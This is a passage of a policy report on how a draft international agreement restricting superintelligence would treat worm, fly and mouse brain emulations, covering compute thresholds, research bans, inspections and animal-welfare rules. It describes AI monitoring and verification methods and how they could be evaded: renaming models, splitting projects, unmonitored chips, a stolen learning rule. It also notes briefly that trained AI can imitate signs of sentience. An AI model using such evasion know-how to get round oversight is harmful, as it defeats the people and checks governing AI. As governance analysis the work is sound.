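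The learning rules of a working mouse model are the most likely to be restricted. In their commentary on the research clause, Scher and colleagues point out that current AI needs far more data than a human does, and take this as evidence that much more efficient algorithms exist. A mammal's learning algorithm could well be one of them. If officials classified it as prohibited, researchers could not publish it. Brain-inspired computer chips might also be restricted, since the ban on designing more efficient AI chips has no exception for designs based on the brain.

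The commentary says the agreement "keeps the door open" to restricting other approaches to AI if they seem likely to lead to superintelligence. Its examples include connectomics and brain-inspired AI, which the agreement would not restrict from the first day. The drafters seem to mean AI built from brain maps, because the other examples are also ways of building AI. But connectomics is also the name for brain mapping itself, so a future rule that used the word without defining it could stop projects like the NIH's mouse program, even though Byrnes argues that maps of the adult cortex reveal little about how it learns.

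If waiting would be a security risk, the head of the technical body could impose such a rule immediately by changing the boundaries of restricted research for 30 days. Keeping the change after that would require approval from the Executive Council, which at first would consist only of the United States and China, each with a veto. Either country could therefore use its veto to protect any emulation program of its own from a permanent ban.

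The web version is much stricter. Its list of restricted research includes "computer artificial intelligence paradigms beyond machine learning", whether or not the research would bring superintelligence closer. If officials regarded brain emulation as such a paradigm, all of it, even OpenWorm, would be at least controlled. Researchers could reply that they are studying worms and flies, not developing AI, but a company like Eon Systems, which hopes to emulate larger brains, would have difficulty making that argument.

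That wording would also exclude FlyGM, because it is machine learning, but might cover the untrained fly model, which is not, even though the untrained model can do less and is no more dangerous. The later draft avoids this odd result by basing coverage on what the research would lead to. That seems a clear improvement, although officials would have to predict the outcome.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement "would not be robust to" the success of other approaches to AI, which would probably need much less computing than deep learning. Brain emulation at insect scale already needs very little computing, so the agreement would have to rely almost entirely on its research clause to cover it.

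### Exceptions and who could grant them

The technical body could make exceptions to the training limits for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else that its head considered safe. An exception could permit a run above 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision, or approve runs in the monitored band by default. The United States or China could veto any exception.

A mouse model for testing epilepsy drugs might qualify as medical technology. A human emulation intended to help with AI safety would have to qualify as something else that is safe, and people disagree about whether it is safe.

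Under the web version, an exception would need a two-thirds vote of a 15-member Executive Council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats but no veto, so no single country could block an exception. Getting ten votes might still be harder than getting the consent of two governments.

In both versions, these exceptions apply only to training. They would not exempt a laboratory from the chip limit or make prohibited research legal. A researcher unsure about the research clause could ask the division in charge to clarify or change its boundary.

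### Verdicts on each model

The table applies the later draft. The middle column follows fairly directly from the text and the estimates above, and the last column lists what officials would have to decide.

| Model | Likely status | What depends on interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenWorm; fly brain model without a body | Permitted | Whether they are AI at all |
| BAAIWorm | Permitted; fitting it almost certainly took far less than 10²² FLOP | Whether a simulated world is a "cyber" domain |
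| Eon fly; untrained fly with fixed synapses | Permitted | The same |
| Untrained fly with learning | Permitted | Whether plasticity is training, though at this size it makes no practical difference |
| FlyGM | Permitted | Whether later work on the same idea would advance general-purpose AI |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku | Permitted at a monitored site | Whether limits on chip connections would apply to it |
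| Future mouse with fixed synapses | Permitted, possibly at a monitored site; fitting it might need approval | Whether methods for fitting it would be on the approved list |
| Future mouse that learns | Permitted, probably at a monitored site | Whether plasticity is training; whether research on its learning rules is restricted |

The chip limit in the web version would not affect either future mouse emulation, but the research clause could cover every model in the table except FlyGM.

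The coalition might also have to lower the thresholds over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train an AI to a given level falls threefold each year. If that continued despite the research restrictions, the thresholds would have to fall at the same rate to give the same protection, and the monitored threshold would be near 10²⁰ FLOP after about four years. FlyGM's training might then need approval. A mouse emulation whose learning counted as training would reach that threshold in 12 days, while a fly emulation would still take about 180 years.

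### Narrower proposals

A halt could also leave all of these models unrestricted. In October 2025, a public statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". Scher and colleagues report that tens of thousands of people signed it, and they offer their draft as one way to implement such a prohibition.

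The statement contains no limits on training, chips or research. Taken literally, it would not affect any worm, fly or mouse model, or even a human emulation, unless the emulation became far more capable than people. Developers could also use a learning rule from a mouse model to build stronger AI, as long as they stopped before superintelligence.

The draft also bans superintelligence "by any means", which would include emulation. It sets the other limits because nobody can reliably predict an AI's abilities before training it, so a ban on superintelligence alone might come too late.

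Scher and colleagues also outline gradual steps towards the full agreement. In the first two stages, the United States and China would exchange information about their most consequential AI systems and notify each other before major training runs. Current animal models are far too small to be included. Negotiations over the training ban, the chip rules and the research restrictions would begin only in the third stage. By then, researchers might know much better whether a mouse emulation is feasible.

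## What oversight each milestone would need

The draft agreement would place almost no restrictions on today's worm and fly models, so closer oversight would require officials to add rules later. They might do so for two reasons. People could misuse a model as AI by turning it into a capable controller or taking a learning rule from it. The model might also be able to suffer, in which case its users could harm it.

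A model that raises less concern about misuse often raises more concern about its welfare, and vice versa. A fly model that closely matches a real fly would make a poor drone pilot, so its accuracy reduces concern about misuse but strengthens the case for asking about its welfare. Retraining the model to fly a drone makes it more useful to a bad actor, but also makes its remaining fly-like behavior weaker evidence that it feels anything. A mouse model that learned as a mouse does would raise both concerns.

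### Existing proposals for preventing misuse

Under the draft agreement, officials could let borderline emulation work continue as controlled research, with monitoring. Scher and colleagues propose that each country set up an agency to stay in touch with researchers in neighboring fields and tell them which work is restricted. The agency would also give them a secure way to report accidental restricted discoveries. A mouse laboratory might need this if it found an efficient learning algorithm while studying memory.

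The United States and China could also interview researchers and place auditors inside "projects difficult to distinguish from restricted research", a description that fits mouse emulation well. Under *Article IX* of the earlier web version, the auditors come from an international agency, which can monitor researchers' whereabouts as well as their employment.

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 mechanisms for checking that nobody is doing banned AI research. The examples come from machine learning, but several would suit an emulation laboratory:

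- Researchers register their plans before starting. Scher expects this mainly to prevent accidental violations, and notes that it is hard to predict what a piece of research will lead to.
- The laboratory keeps records of its code changes, meetings and computing jobs, and hands them over on request. A cryptographically signed ledger of the code would make later tampering easier to detect.
- An AI program reads the laboratory's code and reports only possible violations, so that human inspectors don't see the rest. It would probably flag every new plasticity rule, and a neuroscientist would have to clear the harmless ones.
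- Officials review results before publication.
- Auditors work at the laboratory full time, as resident inspectors have at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

All of these depend on officials knowing that the laboratory exists. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading language models took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop, and knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. A fly model needs only one chip. Officials could request a challenge inspection of a suspected site. But the draft agreement limits these to 20 per country per year, and the Executive Council must agree to each one, so using one on a fly model would be a waste.

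### What an inspector could check

An inspector at a fly or mouse laboratory would need more specific questions. The checks described here are suggestions based on Scher's mechanisms and the tests fly researchers already use.

One question is whether anyone trained the connections. Because the fly maps are public, an inspector can compare every connection in a model with the map by calculating

w_ij / (s_j × A_ij)

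where w_ij is the strength of the connection in the model, A_ij is the synapse count and s_j is the sign. In Shiu and colleagues' model, the result is 0.275 mV for every connection. In Asis's learning model, before any learning, it would be negative for the 44 cells whose sign Asis reversed, and eight times the usual value for one class of connection. Asis disclosed both changes. If someone had trained the synapses one by one, the inspector would find thousands of different values with no such explanation.

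FlyGM would pass this check because its wiring is fixed and training changed other parameters. The inspector therefore also has to examine the parameters that don't come from the map, which make up most of the humanoid controller with fly neuron labels.

The inspector should then ask what the training rewarded. A reward for moving the legs like a real fly is less worrying than one for reaching any place an operator chooses. The inspector should also check for inputs that a real fly's senses could not supply. FlyGM, for example, receives its route as an input. Inputs like this let an operator direct the model, which is most of what makes a controller useful.

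The inspector could confirm the answers by repeating the training, much as the draft agreement would let officials rerun declared jobs at monitored clusters. If FlyGM's training took 10²⁰ FLOP, the previous section's estimate for a billion examples, a single A100 chip could repeat it in about four days at top speed and perhaps two weeks in practice. The new controller should be about as skilled as the old one, though not identical.

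The inspector also needs to know what the model controls. This can change quickly, so developers would have to report new connections as they make them. Mineault's list of stunts that followed the release of the male fly map in September includes a virtual fly that became a cryptocurrency day trader. If it traded with real money, the model was already affecting the world outside its simulation.

### Does it still match the animal?

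A last check is whether the model still behaves like the animal after all the changes its makers have made. This has no agreed standard. Carboncopies' *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community*, a response to the publicity around the Eon fly, calls for careful definitions, success criteria and validation metrics. In March 2026 Eon Systems wrote that it was drafting a framework for specifying the fidelity of emulations and would share it in the "medium-term future", but as of early December there is no public version.

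A useful standard would have to avoid rewarding easy predictions. In Shiu and colleagues' feeding screen, a program that always answered "no" would have scored almost as well as the model. It would be fairer to average the model's success on the 14 cell types that trigger feeding movements and the 92 that don't:

(10/14 + 91/92) / 2 ≈ 85 percent

On this measure, always answering "no" scores 50 percent. The standard should also include a rewired control that the researchers have tuned as carefully as the real wiring. Some of the tests should be ones the developers haven't seen, since they could otherwise train the model to pass. New tests are expensive because each one requires a matching experiment on living animals, so a regulator would probably have to pay for them.

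A controller could score high on the fidelity test and still be dangerous. In the digital sphinx, all the learning happened in the decoder. A developer could similarly train a decoder to aim a weapon while leaving an accurate fly brain unchanged. The fidelity test is therefore useful only alongside the checks on training, inputs and body.

### Could an emulated animal be harmed?

In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), the philosopher Anders Sandberg accepts that the moral status of virtual animals is uncertain and proposes a "principle of analogy" for their treatment. Under this principle, researchers would assume that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original animal, and treat it accordingly. If an experiment would be too painful to do on a mouse, they shouldn't do it on an emulated mouse either.

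Sandberg also has an argument that doesn't depend on whether the software feels anything. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* quotes Sandberg as writing that if pinching a real mouse's tail is cruel, "the same cruel impulse is present" in pinching an emulated one. This argument seems weaker, since people do violent things to video game characters all the time without much sign of cruelty. The case for protection depends mainly on the chance that the emulation can suffer.

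The principle doesn't require anyone to keep an emulated mouse running forever. Laboratories may kill real mice painlessly, so by analogy they could switch off an emulated one. Switching off a human emulation would be much harder to justify. BioEdge (2026) quotes Sandberg's worry that if it is wrong to unplug a human patient, it is also wrong to unplug a damaged emulation, and researchers could end up caring for many "patients" with no prospect of a cure.

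In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, reaches a similar view with a more demanding condition. He calls an animal a "sentience candidate" if the evidence makes it a realistic possibility that it has experiences that feel good or bad. He counts insects, fish and mice as candidates but not *C. elegans*, which he considers a priority for further investigation.

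On this view, a complete neuron-by-neuron emulation of an insect or a mouse is also a sentience candidate if it shows the behavior that made the animal one. Birch accepts that sentience might depend on processes too small to affect behavior, but doesn't think we should risk assuming so. An emulated mouse can't tell anyone it is in pain, and researchers could experiment on as many copies as they liked. Birch fears they could cause an "explosion of suffering" without noticing.

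Nobody can currently settle the objection that software can't feel anything, however accurate it is. Brinz (2026), in *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain*, argues that a simulation shares only a mathematical structure with the brain. If feelings depend on the physical workings of neurons, a mouse model on ordinary chips would have none. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a review of Birch's book and two others, point out that we don't know what consciousness is, which things have it or how to test for it. This uncertainty is a reason to keep precautions modest, but it doesn't justify ignoring the possibility that an emulation could feel.

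A better objection, at least for now, is that existing models are too unlike the animals. When a Reddit user suggested that people were torturing the virtual flies in the September videos, Mineault replied that virtual fly brains are not conscious. Birch's condition supports a similar conclusion about today's models. His signs of sentience for insect-like agents include tending wounds, learning to avoid places where something bad happened, and weighing one motivation against another. The current fly models have no wounds to tend and no hunger to weigh against other motivations. Their learned avoidance of odors comes closest to these signs, but the punishment is only a signal from the program.

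The principle of analogy could also give an emulation too little protection. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, quoted in Gizmodo, warned that the first conscious machines would have all kinds of defects, would experience them, and would have nobody to represent them on an ethics committee. The self-sustaining loop in the smell pathway of Minnick and colleagues' fly was a defect of this general kind. A similar loop in a mouse emulation's pain pathway might cause suffering that no healthy mouse has, so a welfare review should look for faults as well as painful experiments.

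Training makes the behavioral evidence harder to interpret. Birch warns that an AI trained on human writing can imitate the signs of sentience without being sentient. This "gaming problem" doesn't arise for a true neuron-by-neuron emulation, because nothing has taught it what people find convincing. A controller trained to imitate recordings of real flies is somewhere in between. If it limped after an injury, it might be copying flies that limped in the recordings. An inspector would therefore need the training records to judge a model's welfare as well as to prevent misuse.

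### What animal-research law covers

Existing animal-research law in the UK, the EU and the US doesn't reach software. It doesn't protect real worms or flies either.

| Law | Animals it covers in research |
|---|---|
| UK: Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 | Living vertebrates other than humans, and living cephalopods such as octopuses |
| EU: Directive 2010/63/EU | Live vertebrates other than humans, including some larvae and fetuses, and live cephalopods |
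| US: Animal Welfare Act | Many warm-blooded animals, but not rats and mice bred for research |
| US: Public Health Service policy | Live vertebrates in research that the service's agencies, such as the NIH, fund |

These laws affect mouse emulation only through the experiments that supply its data. A British laboratory needs a license to record from a living mouse's brain, but not to run a model based on the recordings. British and EU law also require researchers to use methods without live animals wherever they can. If a mouse emulation became accurate enough to replace some experiments, these laws would push researchers to use it without limiting what they did to it.

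Giving emulations the same legal protection as animals would achieve little. The philosopher Susan Schneider has proposed that AIs that might be conscious should get the legal protections that other sentient beings have. Birch objects that many places protect sentient animals badly, so equal treatment could just as easily mean neglecting the AIs too. With the same protection as real animals, an emulated fly would not be covered by any of the laws in the table, and neither would an emulated laboratory mouse at an American company that took no federal money.

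Emulations would need new welfare rules. *Sims and Vulnerability*, a philosophy paper about emulated minds, argues that protecting them depends more on designing institutions than on individual ethics. This seems right for emulated animals too, since a careful researcher can't control what other people do with a published model.

### Light and strict schemes

Metzinger has proposed the strictest rule, a global ban until 2050 on all research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so. One option Birch considers for defining the ban's scope is to cover every clear path to a sentience candidate, including emulating the nervous system of any animal that is itself a candidate. That would stop work on fly models today but allow work on worm models. Birch thinks a ban deserves debate but may go further than necessary, partly because emulations could eventually replace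 experiments on living animals.

Birch's alternative is to license companies whose work has even a small chance of creating a sentience candidate. To get a license, a company would sign up to a code of practice, which might require a written justification, review by an independent panel, immediate publication of any behavior that counts as a sign of sentience in animals, and disclosure of how many candidates the work creates. Birch also argues that the rules should be written before the first candidate appears.

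Neither Birch nor the draft agreement sets out different duties for worms, flies and mice. The schemes in the table are this report's own suggestion, combining tools from both. "Notice" means telling a regulator, "registration" means filing a description and keeping it up to date, and "license" means getting permission first.

| Model | Trigger | Light duty | Strict duty | Cost of strict duty | Way around it |
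|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | Model runs in a closed loop | None | Notice | Small, but it falls on volunteers | Copy the public code |
| Fly with fixed synapses | Light: model controls something outside a simulation. Strict: any closed loop | Notice | Registration | Paperwork for students and hobbyists | Run it privately on a laptop |
| Fly that learns | Synapses change while it runs | Registration | Panel review of each study | Weeks of delay | Add the learning rule after registering |
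| Model retrained for a task | Training for a task or body the animal doesn't have | Same rules as any trained controller | License, with the reward, inputs and body on file | Slower robotics research | Delete the neuron labels |
| Mouse | Work begins on a model that learns, whatever share of the brain it covers | Registration, and review of learning rules before publication | License, auditor and welfare panel | Months of delay; some results stay secret | Split the project up, or move it to a country outside the agreement |

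The light duties seem sufficient for everything except the mouse.

The worm models need no oversight of their own. Birch ranks the worm as a priority for investigation, but that is a reason for funding research on whether worms can suffer, not for overseeing the models. OpenWorm also has too few maintainers to spend their time on paperwork that would protect no one.

Registering every copy of a fly emulation with fixed synapses would be hopeless, as the rush of hobbyist videos in September showed. The rule would burden the laboratories that obeyed it and miss everyone else. It is more practical to require notice only when a model controls something outside the simulation, such as a robot or a trading account, because that is easier to detect than a program on a laptop. Toys and small classroom robots could be exempt.

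A fly model that learns should be registered, with a page or so describing its learning rule, its punishment signals and the number of runs. Panel review would be too much at this stage, and might have stopped an unfunded researcher like Asis from adding a kind of learning that biologists already knew about. Review would become reasonable if a model had its own pain pathway and internal needs such as hunger, and began to show the signs of sentience on Birch's list. The number of runs should be on file because it can grow quickly. Minnick and colleagues' main experiment took 180 runs, not counting controls.

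A special license for retrained brain models would mainly lead developers to stop calling them brain models, because removing the labels would not affect a controller's performance. It would be better to apply the same rules to every trained controller for a given robot, vehicle or weapon, and to regulate attempts to improve general-purpose AI under the draft agreement's research clause.

A mouse emulation justifies the strict scheme, mainly because nobody could take back a published learning rule. Learning should trigger the scheme, not the share of the brain that the model covers. A threshold of 90 percent of the neurons would miss a model of only the cortex and hippocampus, which might already contain the algorithm that AI developers want. Several laboratories could also stay below the threshold by each building a part.

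Auditing would add little to the cost of such a large project. If two full-time auditors cost $300,000 a year each, they would add $6 million over ten years, less than 1 percent of Schons's billion-dollar estimate for a first mouse emulation. Fear of breaking the law could do more damage. Scher guesses informally that making frontier AI research illegal would cut effort on it to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. Emulation is already a tiny field, and many of its researchers might leave if they couldn't tell whether their work was legal. A license should therefore state in advance which experiments are allowed.

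The two kinds of oversight would also conflict over publication. Birch's code would require a laboratory to announce signs of sentience immediately, while the draft agreement could forbid it from publishing how the mouse learns. In most cases the laboratory could publish what the model did and withhold the learning rule. The welfare panel would still need to see the rule, so its members would need clearance.

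Evading the rules would be harder with a mouse than with a fly, at least at first. A cluster big enough for a mouse model is fairly easy to hide, but scanning a whole mouse brain takes rooms full of microscopes and a very large budget. Regulators could require a license to do the scanning or to receive the data. This would stop working once somebody published a complete map, as has already happened for the fly.

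Scher describes a backstop that might still catch a stolen or secretly discovered learning rule. Inspectors would review the code for training runs at monitored clusters and look for undeclared methods. A developer who wanted to use the mouse's rule on a large scale would normally need such a cluster. But if the rule reduced the computing needed by enough, the developer could train a powerful AI on a few unmonitored chips without inspectors seeing the code.
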